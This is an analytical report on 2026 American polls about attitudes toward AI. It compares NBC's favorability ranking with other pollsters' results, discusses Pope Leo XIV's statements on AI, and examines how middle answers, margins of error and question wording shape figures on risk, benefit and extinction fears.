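Colbert's and Iran's scores come from smaller samples. Only half the voters rated Colbert, so his net score has a margin of error of about 6.7 points. Iran was rated by 753 voters, but its margin is about 4.6 points, narrower than AI's, because opinion of Iran was so one-sided. Neither margin is large enough to change the ranking, since Colbert finished 17 points ahead of Rubio and Iran finished 31 points behind the Democratic Party.

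AI's rank is much less certain. As in the comparison with ICE, a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance. The Republican Party, Harris, Newsom, ICE and the Democratic Party were all closer to AI than that, and Trump was about eight points away. Among all registered voters, AI could have ranked anywhere from about eighth to thirteenth.

### Three patterns of opinion

Trump, like ICE, draws strong feelings on both sides. About three-quarters of voters felt either very positive or very negative about him, and only 6% were neutral. Such strong opinions can be stable. In every Trump reading in the toplines from January 2018 onward, between 41% and 50% of people felt very negative about him.

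Pope Leo is at the other extreme, with half of the voters either neutral about him (36%) or unable to rate him (14%). His positive share was almost the same as Trump's, 42% to 41%, and Trump had more "very positive" ratings. National Catholic Reporter wrote that voters viewed Leo more favorably than the president, which is right on net score, but the 46-point gap between their net scores comes almost entirely from negative ratings, 8% for Leo and 53% for Trump.

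AI had as few "very" answers as Leo, but most of AI's were negative. Another 45% of voters chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative" for AI, the most for any name on the list. Dislike of AI was broad but mild. Seven other names had a larger negative share, and only Leo and Colbert had a smaller "very negative" share. AI ranked so low mainly because its positive share was the lowest on the list apart from Iran's.

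Iran, which the United States was bombing at the time, had fewer "very negative" ratings (40%) than Trump or ICE (47% each). Americans seem to feel their strongest dislike for the other side in domestic politics.

### Names that many voters don't know

Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had almost the same totals as AI. His ratings were 27% positive and 45% negative, and AI's were 26% and 46%. But nearly all the voters who didn't take a side on AI called themselves neutral, while almost half of those who didn't take a side on Newsom couldn't rate him.

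Voters who can't rate a subject pull its net score toward zero. One way to correct for this is to divide the net score by the share of voters who could give a rating. Newsom's minus 18 becomes −18 / 0.87, or about minus 21, and Ocasio-Cortez's minus 11 becomes −11 / 0.85, or about minus 13. AI stays at minus 20. On this measure Newsom ranks just below AI and Ocasio-Cortez just below Trump, though these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

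The correction assumes that people who don't know a name would divide the same way as those who do, but Ocasio-Cortez's ratings suggest they may not. In March 2019, shortly after she entered Congress, 28% of adults couldn't rate her, 23% had positive feelings and 34% negative. By 2026 only 15% of voters couldn't rate her, and her positive and negative shares had each risen by eight points, leaving her net score at minus 11. The earlier poll covered all adults, and some people will have changed their minds in seven years, but the newly informed appear to have split evenly between positive and negative.

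The press mostly ignored the margin of error. Mediaite's *Wild New Poll Finds That Trump Is More Popular Than Newsom* called Trump's score noticeably better than Newsom's and Harris's. Trump's positive rating was 14 points higher than Newsom's, but his negative rating was also eight points higher. That leaves a six-point gap in net score, which is smaller than the gap's margin of error of at least eight points.

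### Leo and earlier popes

NBC's pollsters have asked about four popes since 1998. All the readings before Leo's covered adults in general instead of registered voters.

| Pope | Date | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Don't know or not sure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Paul II | January 1998 | 65% | 7% | 23% | 5% | +58 |
| Benedict XVI | February 2013 | 30% | 17% | 42% | 11% | +13 |
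| Francis | July 2013 | 35% | 5% | 30% | 30% | +30 |
| Francis | December 2013 | 57% | 5% | 24% | 14% | +52 |
| Francis | March 2014 | 55% | 7% | 26% | 12% | +48 |
| Francis | March 2015 | 55% | 6% | 24% | 15% | +49 |
| Leo XIV | March 2026 | 42% | 8% | 36% | 14% | +34 |

Popes usually do well in American polls, so Leo's first place on a list made up mostly of politicians isn't very surprising. The most useful comparison is with Francis in December 2013, when he, like Leo in March 2026, had been pope for nine or ten months. In each poll, 14% of respondents couldn't rate the pope. Francis had 57% positive ratings to Leo's 42%, and most of the difference is in neutral ratings. Part of it could come from polling registered voters instead of all adults, or from the texted form, which the pollsters didn't use in 2013. Still, many voters in March 2026 seem to have heard of Leo without forming much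 of an opinion of him.

Other pollsters' figures show how much a pope's rating depends on the respondents' religion. Good Morning America reported that John Paul II had a net rating of plus 43 among Americans and plus 72 among Catholics in 1987. In March 2005, near the end of his life, his rating was plus 51 among Americans and plus 79 among Catholics.

### What Leo has said about AI

Leo had spoken about AI several times before NBC's interviews. In a message to a conference on AI and ethics, he warned that the technology could harm young people's intellectual, neurological and spiritual development, according to The Independent's *Pope Leo issues stark warning about AI’s effects on children*. In *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), he sent good wishes to a congress on AI in medicine whose theme was human dignity. The following month, speaking to Catholic researchers, he asked how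 to ensure that AI serves the common good and doesn't just concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, according to the Vatican's *Address of the Holy Father* (2025).

Pope Leo's most prominent statement on AI came almost twelve weeks after the poll's last interview. It was his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced its publication on May 25. Leo had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. In the new encyclical, Leo XIV called for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good ahead of profit.

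At its presentation, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". Mares reported in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be 'disarmed'* that Leo had reached this view after talking with people in the industry, some of whom warned him about autonomous weapons that humans could not effectively govern. He has since chosen "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace" as the title for the Catholic Church's World Day of Peace on January 1, 2027, according to ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme*.

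In August, Pope Leo called AI and human dignity "one of the defining questions of our age" in a speech to Catholic legislators (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he also told them algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family. Later that month, he warned an institute of public administration against leaving decisions about human life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI, warns against entrusting decisions about life*.

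By the fall, Pope Leo was saying more about enforcement. On October 30 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles were already known, and that the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions able to apply them. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quoted his call for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to remedy harm. He also said that machines are tools, not persons, and should not have legal status.

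None of this means Pope Leo opposes AI itself. On December 2 he encouraged Nobel Peace Prize winners to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'*.

### Are the two ratings connected?

Pope Leo, a critic of how companies and governments use AI, was the most popular name on the list, while AI ranked near the bottom. If the two ratings are connected, voters might like Leo partly because he shares their worries about AI, or they might worry more because someone they respect does.

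The poll can't test either idea. The pollsters didn't ask whether voters knew what Leo had said about AI, and most of his best-known statements came later. The published totals also don't show whether the same people liked Leo and disliked AI. Since 42% were positive about him and 46% were negative about AI, all of Leo's admirers could have disliked AI, or none of them.

A breakdown of AI ratings by feelings toward Leo would show how the two ratings are related, but not why. Age, religion or party could affect both. Leo is also the first American pope, and he speaks about many things besides AI. In April he urged Americans to ask Congress to work for peace, and Trump falsely claimed that Leo had said Iran could have a nuclear weapon. Good Morning America reported that 66% of Americans reacted positively to Leo's appeal, while 57% reacted negatively to a post by Trump attacking him. A change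 in Leo's rating between March and the summer could therefore have more to do with Iran than with the encyclical.

The pollsters could run a weak test with the data they have. They randomized the order of the names, so about half the voters rated Leo before AI. If they recorded the order, they could check whether those voters rated AI more harshly, though a difference in net score of less than about ten points could be due to chance. This test would only measure the effect of being reminded of the pope. In a proper experiment, the pollsters would tell a random half of the respondents what Leo has said about AI, then ask everyone to rate AI.

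### Is it fair to rank a technology beside politicians?

One strength of the comparison is that nearly all the ratings come from the same voters in the same week, on the same five-point scale. A sample with too many people who rate everything harshly would lower every score but affect the order less. The comparison also puts AI's minus 20 in context, since twelve of the fourteen names had negative scores and the median was minus 13, about seven points above AI.

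"Feelings" toward these names can mean very different things. A rating of Newsom may largely reflect whether someone would vote for him. A rating of Iran could be about its government, its people or the war, and "AI" was at least as open to interpretation as "Iran".

AI also has no party to rally voters behind it, as a presidential nominee does, and Harris's ratings in the toplines show how much that support can matter. In July 2024, 15% of voters felt very positive about her. That rose to 31% by September, when she was the Democratic nominee, and was back down to 16% in March 2026, long after the campaign. Her net score went from minus 18 to plus 3 and then to minus 17.

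That argument has limits, because being associated with a party doesn't guarantee positive feelings even among that party's voters. In this poll 42% of voters identified with or leaned toward the Democratic Party, but only 30% had positive feelings about it, so more than a quarter of its own supporters must have been neutral or negative. AI also has no party leading the opposition to it, which may be why so few voters felt very negative about it. If one party adopted AI as a cause, AI would probably gain both devoted supporters and bitter opponents, as ICE has, and its net score could rise or fall.

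The bigger problem is that AI's rank, unlike its score, depends on what else is on the list, and the pollsters chose mostly politicians and subjects that divide the parties. Comparing AI with social media or nuclear power, or politicians with the heads of AI companies, would be more informative, but NBC's list had no other technology and no AI company or executive. The poll can show that AI was about as unpopular as several leading politicians, but not whether a score of minus 20 is unusually bad for a technology.

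## AI's favorability when polls offer other answers

Several pollsters don't offer a neutral answer, which 27% of voters chose for AI in NBC's poll. In those pollsters' surveys, at least 42% of voters view AI favorably, compared with 26% in NBC's.

### The same names without a neutral answer

Fox News (2026) asked the question closest to NBC's about six weeks later. From April 17 to 20, it polled 1,001 registered voters with much the same mix of calls and texts as NBC. It asked whether they had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of seven names and offered no neutral answer. Six of the names had also been on NBC's list.

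| Name | NBC, positive–negative | NBC, neutral or unsure | Fox, favorable–unfavorable | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 26–46 | 28% | 43–54 | +17 | +8 |
| Democratic Party | 30–52 | 18% | 42–58 | +12 | +6 |
| Sanctuary cities | 33–43 | 24% | 38–55 | +5 | +12 |
| Republican Party | 37–51 | 12% | 42–58 | +5 | +7 |
| ICE | 38–56 | 6% | 42–58 | +4 | +2 |
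| Donald Trump | 41–53 | 6% | 40–60 | −1 | +7 |

The order of these six can easily change from one poll to another. AI was second to last of the six in NBC's poll, but in Fox's it had the best net score, minus 11, which was five points above ICE. The margin of error on that gap is 8.6 points by the formula used earlier for net scores, so Fox's poll doesn't prove that voters prefer AI to ICE.

ICE's ratings were almost the same in both polls, probably because so few of NBC's voters were neutral about it. That suggests the two samples were similar, and that AI's positive share was higher in Fox's poll mostly because the polls offered different answers. If nobody changed their mind between the polls, about two-thirds of NBC's neutral voters would have called AI favorable when they had to choose. Neutral voters also seem to have leaned favorable on the Democratic Party but unfavorable on sanctuary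 cities, so no single correction works for every name.

The two-thirds figure is rough. AI's net score was nine points better in Fox's poll than in NBC's, but the margin of error on that difference is about eight points before accounting for weighting. The neutral voters could therefore still have split evenly. Fox also asked about "artificial intelligence technology", while NBC asked about "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence", and the word "technology" may have made some voters think of useful tools.

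### What a neutral answer means

Some people who choose a middle answer hold a middle view. Others lean one way but choose the middle because it takes less thought, which survey researchers call satisficing. Still others have no opinion and would rather not admit it.

In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith tested how often people choose a middle answer because they have no opinion. Their data came from face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Each person answered one question, on the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and the choices included a "neither" answer. Interviewers asked those who picked it whether their opinion was in the middle or they didn't have one, and the vast majority said they had no opinion.

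More people have an opinion about AI in 2026 than had one about nanotechnology in 2008, so the share without an opinion is probably lower among NBC's neutral voters. But "neutral" was the easiest answer for people without an opinion, because NBC's format gave them few alternatives. The pollsters told voters to say so if they didn't know a name, and hardly anyone can claim never to have heard of AI.

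"Neutral" was also the easiest answer for people with mixed feelings. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned, and 37% chose "equally concerned and excited". Some of them would presumably have chosen "neutral" on NBC's scale despite strong feelings in both directions.

Experiments on middle answers usually offer the middle option to only a random half of the sample. Offering it has enlarged the middle group by 10 to almost 50 percentage points. Evidence is mixed on whether it also changes the balance between the two sides. According to a review by Sturgis and colleagues, Schuman and Presser found little sign that it does. Two other teams found that the balance did change, but not in a consistent direction.

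Leaving out the neutral answer doesn't necessarily give a truer figure. In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic analyzed a 1992 European experiment with statements about science and technology. Offering a middle answer reduced random error without making the answers less valid. Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Malhotra and others, who asked people in the middle which way they leaned. Counting these leaners as mild supporters or opponents made the measure worse, and the researchers concluded that people who chose the midpoint "belonged there".

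NBC's 26% is probably the better estimate of how many voters like AI, while Fox's 43% is more useful for predicting how they would vote if they had to take a side, as in a referendum.

### NBC's 26% and Navigator's 49%

The gap between NBC and Navigator Research is wider. Navigator's first rating of AI, in December 2025, was 49% favorable and 41% unfavorable. According to Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025), the polling firm Global Strategy Group checked that survey's online volunteers against a voter file. For other subjects in the same survey, the wording was "Please indicate how favorable or unfavorable you are to each one", and the only answer besides favorable and unfavorable ones was "don't know". The AI question evidently had the same form, since only about 10% of voters gave neither a favorable nor an unfavorable answer.

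The table shows what NBC's result would have been if its neutral voters had taken sides in different ways, and so how much of the 23-point gap in positive ratings the neutral answer could explain.

| How NBC's neutral voters divide | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as everyone else | 35.8% | 63.3% | −27.5 |
| Evenly | 39.5% | 59.5% | −20 |
| Two to one in AI's favor | 44% | 55% | −11 |
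| All in AI's favor | 53% | 46% | +7 |

Splitting NBC's neutral voters evenly would add 13.5 points to AI's positive share, and splitting them two to one in its favor would add 18. Both figures are too high for a comparison with Navigator, because some neutral voters would have said "don't know". If a third had, NBC's unsure group would match Navigator's 10%. Splitting the rest evenly would then give 35% positive and 55% negative, and splitting them two to one would give 38% and 52%. On those assumptions, the neutral answer explains 9 to 12 points of the 23-point gap, or about half.

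Negative ratings are a firmer test because removing a neutral answer can push people into the negative group but can't move anyone out of it. Yet NBC, which offered a neutral answer, had 46% negative, while Navigator, which didn't, had 41%. At least five points must therefore come from something other than the answer options, such as Navigator's use of online volunteers, a real worsening of opinion over the winter, or chance.

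By September 2026, Navigator's figures were easier to reconcile with NBC's. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 42% viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably. NBC's March results would match those figures if 16 percentage points of the neutral group moved to favorable, five to unfavorable and six to "don't know".

### Other ratings of AI

The highest rating came from the polling firm HarrisX, which found in July 2026 that 56% of 2,011 registered voters viewed AI favorably and 36% unfavorably (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). The net score of plus 20 was 29 points above Navigator's in September. Opinion could have soured somewhat over the summer, but hardly by that much, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two firms find and question people. HarrisX also asked whether AI could help people spend less time on repetitive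 tasks, and 72% agreed. If that question came first, it may have led voters to rate AI more favorably.

Other pollsters have asked questions similar to favorability. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. YouGov (2026) asked how much people trust AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect it will have on the country over ten years. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), like Pew, asked whether people were more excited or more concerned. The table shows these results beside the favorability ratings, and its "positive" category covers favorable, good, trusting and excited answers.

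| Pollster | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Middle answer | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrab (HarrisX) | July 2026 | 2,011 registered voters | Favorability | None reported | 56% | 36% | +20 |
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Favorability | None | 49% | 41% | +8 |
| Navigator Research | September 2026 | About 1,000 registered voters | Favorability | None | 42% | 51% | −9 |
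| Navigator Research | October 2026 | About 1,000 registered voters | Favorability | None | 46% | 45% | +1 |
| Fox News | April 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Favorability | None | 43% | 54% | −11 |
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Feelings | Neutral, 27% | 26% | 46% | −20 |
| Napolitan News Service | July 2025 | Registered voters | Good or bad for America | Neither | 48% | 28% | +20 |
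| Napolitan News Service | December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Good or bad for America | Neither, 14% | 41% | 40% | +1 |
| YouGov | February 2026 | Adults | Trust | None | 35% | 58% | −23 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Effect on the US in ten years | Yes | 17% | 42% | −25 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Effect on the US in ten years | Yes | 18% | 39% | −21 |
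| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | Adults | Excited or concerned | Equally, 38% | 10% | 50% | −40 |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Excited or concerned | Equally, 37% | 9% | 52% | −43 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Excited or concerned | Neutral, 19% | 18% | 56% | −38 |

The net scores range from plus 20 to minus 43, mostly because the pollsters asked about different things. Questions about excitement and concern give the worst scores, but someone who uses a chatbot every day and enjoys it can still be more worried than excited about where AI is going. Earlier questions in a poll also affect the scores. The AI Policy Institute asked about excitement after a dozen questions about AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI systems.

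Even within one poll, people's answers can depend on which aspect of AI they have in mind. In November 2025, Fox News found that 50% of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life, but 37% thought it was good for society in general.

### Has opinion worsened since March?

KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported that 70% of adults were more worried than excited about AI, based on an NBC News survey of more than 7,000 adults released in September 2026. That question differs from the one behind the minus 20 in March, so the survey can't show whether AI's favorability has changed. Results also vary too much between pollsters to compare, say, Fox in April with HarrisX in July. The best evidence of change comes from pollsters who repeated their own question.

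Annenberg's two surveys are the best timed for measuring change since NBC's poll, with one conducted around the time of NBC's interviews and the other in early summer. AI's net score rose from minus 25 to minus 21 between them. That rise is too small to distinguish from no change, because its margin of error is about seven points if both surveys had the design effect of 1.68 that Annenberg reported for the earlier one.

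Navigator's net score fell 17 points between December and September, about twice the 8.3-point margin of error. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the margin to about 10 points, and the drop would still be clear. But some or all of the drop could have happened before NBC's interviews.

Other poll series point to an earlier decline. In Napolitan's surveys, AI's net score dropped from plus 20 in July 2025 to plus 1 that December. *39% Say AI is Good for America* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) reports a poll of another 1,000 voters on March 9 and 10, less than a week after NBC's interviews ended. The 39% share was only two points below December's. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to nearly four in ten in 2026, according to Bentley University and Gallup figures reported by Semafor.

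Pew's figures barely changed over the same year. Half of adults were already more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and perhaps more of these worried people later came to dislike it.

AI's reputation clearly got worse between mid-2025 and the fall of 2026, and much of the decline seems to have come before March. Whether it fell further after that is uncertain. Annenberg found no change up to July, and the evidence for a later drop comes largely from Navigator's September survey, which Navigator's next survey partly contradicted.

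### Was the October rebound real?

Navigator's net score for AI rose from minus 9 in September to plus 1 in its October 1–5 survey. If about 1,000 voters answered each time, the margin of error on the change is 8.4 points, and chance alone would produce a swing of ten points or more in about one pair of surveys in fifty. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin is 10.3 points, and chance would produce such a swing in about one pair in eighteen. The rise is therefore borderline statistically significant, and people are more likely to notice and report a large swing than a small one.

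Navigator Research treated it as a real shift and described views of AI as "fast-moving". It noted that the survey came a few weeks after Trump's summit with technology companies, where he argued that they should regulate themselves and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". It also noted that a third of Americans were hearing an equal mix of good and bad news about AI.

The summit explanation fits one detail, the 16-point rise in AI's net score among Republicans, who are the most likely to follow Trump's lead. If they made up about two-fifths of the sample, they account for roughly six of the ten points, and everyone else moved by about six points, which could easily be chance. But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the renaming order.

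Republicans had also only returned to about where they started. Their net score was plus 17 in December, minus 1 in September and plus 15 in October. Men aged 55 and over went from plus 10 to minus 10 to plus 12. Opinion may have dipped, perhaps after AI leaders' calls in September to slow the technology down, and then recovered. Or the September sample may have happened to include too many Republicans and older men who dislike AI.

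Averaging the two later surveys reduces the noise and gives minus 4, which is 12 points below December. That drop exceeds the margin of error, which is about seven points, or nine with a design effect of 1.5. AI was therefore less popular in the fall than it had been the previous December, even if September made the drop look too steep. Another reading near zero wouldn't show whether the rebound was real, because it could result from either a lasting recovery or an unlucky September sample. Navigator could find out by questioning the September respondents again.

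## Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits

In NBC's poll, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% said the reverse. The 23-point lead has a margin of error of 5.7 points by the formula used earlier for net scores, or about 7 with a design effect of 1.5, so chance can't explain it.

The question had no middle answer, so people with weak opinions probably picked a side anyway. Voters were almost as ready to choose on AI as on immigration, which Americans have argued about for generations. In the same poll, 9% didn't choose a side on AI, and 8% didn't when asked whether immigration helps the country more than it hurts, also without a middle answer.

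### Seeing more risk without disliking AI

Although 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, only 46% had negative feelings toward it. At least 11% of voters therefore chose the risks without having negative feelings, or 10% if rounding exaggerated the gap as much as possible. The true share is higher if anyone who dislikes AI chose the benefits. Similarly, 34% chose the benefits but only 26% had positive feelings, so at least 8% chose the benefits without having positive feelings.

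A person can, without contradiction, feel fine about AI and think its risks outweigh its benefits. Suppose a voter expects AI to save them $1,000 worth of time this year, but sees a 2% chance that a criminal will use it to steal $80,000 from them. The expected loss is 2% of $80,000, or $1,600, which is more than the gain. This voter will probably come out ahead and may enjoy using a chatbot, but has a good reason to say that the risks outweigh the benefits.

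Fox's April poll also suggests that some voters have a favorable opinion of AI but don't say its benefits outweigh its risks. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 43% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI, nine points more than the share of voters in NBC's poll who said the benefits were greater. If the two samples were alike, this group would make up at least 9% of voters.

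Mixed views also turn up within single polls. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also described American adults as seeing both risks and benefits in AI.

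### What the question left open

The question began "In general, would you say" and didn't name any particular risk or benefit. One voter might have thought about their own inbox and another about the world's power grids, and they could have given opposite answers without disagreeing. The question also didn't specify a time period, and a tool that is useful this year could be dangerous in twenty years. The 57% who chose the risks may include both voters who were thinking of a likely nuisance, such as more spam, and voters who were thinking of an unlikely catastrophe.

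NBC's poll didn't offer a middle answer, and this mattered a great deal. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported a survey in which people could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Another 39% said it does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. These shares are about a third and three-quarters smaller, respectively, than the shares who chose risks and benefits in NBC's poll. The comparison is loose because Gallup surveyed adults instead of registered voters and asked about harm instead of risk. Still, it suggests that most of the 34% who chose benefits in NBC's poll weren't very sure of their answer.

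Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* comes closest to showing a trend on this question, using four polls of adults between August 2023 and January 2026. Respondents chose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. The share choosing the risks rose in every age group, and by January 2026 more respondents chose the risks than the benefits in every group except ages 25 to 34. NBC's result two months later was consistent with these earlier polls.

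### Harm to daily life, to society and over ten years

Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% of adults expected more harm and 38% more good, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). By March 2026 the figures were 55% and 34%, almost the same as NBC's. In September, Quinnipiac University found 53% and 34%, a change well within the margin of error.

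The 11-point rise in the year to March came partly from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good fell by only four. AI's effect on people's lives had apparently not changed much in the meantime. In both years 21% of adults said AI affected their day-to-day life a lot, and in March 2026 47% said it affected them only a little or not at all. The growing pessimism probably had more to do with what people expected or had heard than with how AI had affected them.

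In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, adults rated AI's effects on society and on themselves separately. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad. The poll surveyed 2,545 adults and has a margin of error of two points for the full sample (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026), so a clear majority considered AI bad for society, but opinion on its personal effects was tied.

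The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys on AI's impact on the country over ten years found almost no change between winter and summer. They are better evidence of stability than two polls of different people would be, because 1,241 people took part in both. Among them, the share who answered negatively fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3.

| Pollster | Date | What people judged | Risks, harm or bad | Benefits, help or good | Middle answer |
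|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | AI in general | 57% | 34% | 2%, volunteered |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | April 2025 | Their day-to-day life | 44% | 38% | None |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Their day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | None |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Their day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | None |
| Balara (Fox News) | April 2026 | People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | No difference, 28% |
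| Balara (Fox News) | April 2026 | Their own personal life | 30% | 26% | No difference, 43% |
| Gallup | 2026 | AI in general | 39% | 9% | Equal, 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | The US over ten years | 42% | 17% | Equal, 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | The US over ten years | 39% | 18% | Equal, 35% |
| ABC News | October 2026 | Society | 57% | 42% | None |
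| ABC News | October 2026 | Themselves | 49% | 50% | None |

More respondents gave the negative answer than the positive one in every row except the last, but negative answers reached a majority only where the pollster offered no middle answer. Only some of the questions therefore support the claim that most Americans think AI does more harm than good.

### Which risks and which benefits

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll also found that 73% of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, 54% that it would increase economic inequality and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Among the risks for which ABC News gave party figures, inequality divided the parties most, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rating it a high risk.

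People expected much less from the benefits. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, although chatbots already do this for many of their users. News Radio 920 AM's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that just 20% believed AI would increase productivity. If that question used the same scale as the one on everyday tasks, the 20% includes only people who saw a big chance of this, and others will have seen some chance.

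That scale also makes the risks and benefits hard to compare, because "high risk" can describe something unlikely but terrible, while "big chance" refers only to likelihood. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster and a one-in-ten chance of curing a disease could reasonably call the first a high risk without calling the second a big chance.

Fox's poll asked whether AI mostly helps, mostly hurts or makes no difference in each area. Voters were most negative about privacy, where 63% said it hurts and 13% said it helps. More voters also saw harm than help for job creation (56% to 21%) and the national economy (42% to 27%). The country's competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more voters saw help than harm (38% to 32%).

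Annenberg's respondents seem to contradict Fox's result on competitiveness. Only 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one. The most likely explanation is that the two questions mean different things. Fox's voters judged whether AI makes the country more competitive, but a negative impact on competition with China could mean that the US falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Another 30% of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure, the largest share for any of the 13 areas in the surveys.

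Twelve of those 13 areas had a negative balance, from minus 7 for the effectiveness of government services to minus 63 for privacy. Children's safety online was at minus 50. The exception was medical research and discoveries, where 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise described Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI. People seem to trust AI less in health care in general than in medical research. In Quinnipiac's March poll, adults split almost evenly on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good.

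About a third of Annenberg's respondents expected AI's good and bad effects to be equal, though nearly everyone would expect it to be bad for the country if they simply counted the areas of life it would help and harm. Some may think a few medical breakthroughs would make up for a lot of lost privacy. Voters in NBC's poll had to make the same trade-off in a single answer, and NBC didn't ask how they made it.

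### Human extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction from AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

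These results conflict less than they appear to. "Likely" usually means a probability above one half, but a person could call a 5% risk of extinction high, and anyone who puts the risk at 1% has reason to be concerned. Quinnipiac also asked only about a potential threat to survival, which humanity might well overcome. The 73% figure therefore doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to wipe them out.

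People probably don't have such exact probabilities in mind, though. "High risk" should be a much easier standard to meet than "likely", but it got only six points more support, and that was in a different poll four months later. Many respondents may interpret both as "Does this worry you a lot?"

Jain's figures on priorities support that suspicion. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% both thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. That group was hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority, which is strange if they meant their answer literally.

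Still, the headline's "don't care" overstates the result. Voters who can pick only two issues may choose the problems hurting them now. In NBC's March poll, 48% put inflation and the cost of living among their top two. Others may think extinction is decades away, or that no politician can prevent it. Jain's question apparently measured something between a firm prediction and a vague fear, and the published figures can't show where most people fall between the two.

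Quinnipiac's September poll asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. When CBS News asked separately about AI models acting on their own to harm people, most Americans said they were worried about that too.

### Worry and the pace of development

In the September NBC News survey that KYMA reported, 70% of adults were more worried than excited about AI. The March poll asked a different question of a different population, so the difference between its 57% and September's 70% does not show a trend.

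The 70% is also higher than the 52% who told Pew Research Center (2026) in June that they were more concerned than excited. But if the 37% who chose Pew's middle answer had split evenly between the two sides, Pew's result would also have been about 70%. The two surveys probably found much the same mood, but NBC's apparently gave people with mixed feelings less opportunity to say so.

AP-NORC found in October that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac's March poll asked about expectations, and 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said it was about as fast. People who expected the current pace can still think it is too fast, so Quinnipiac's question probably understates the unease.

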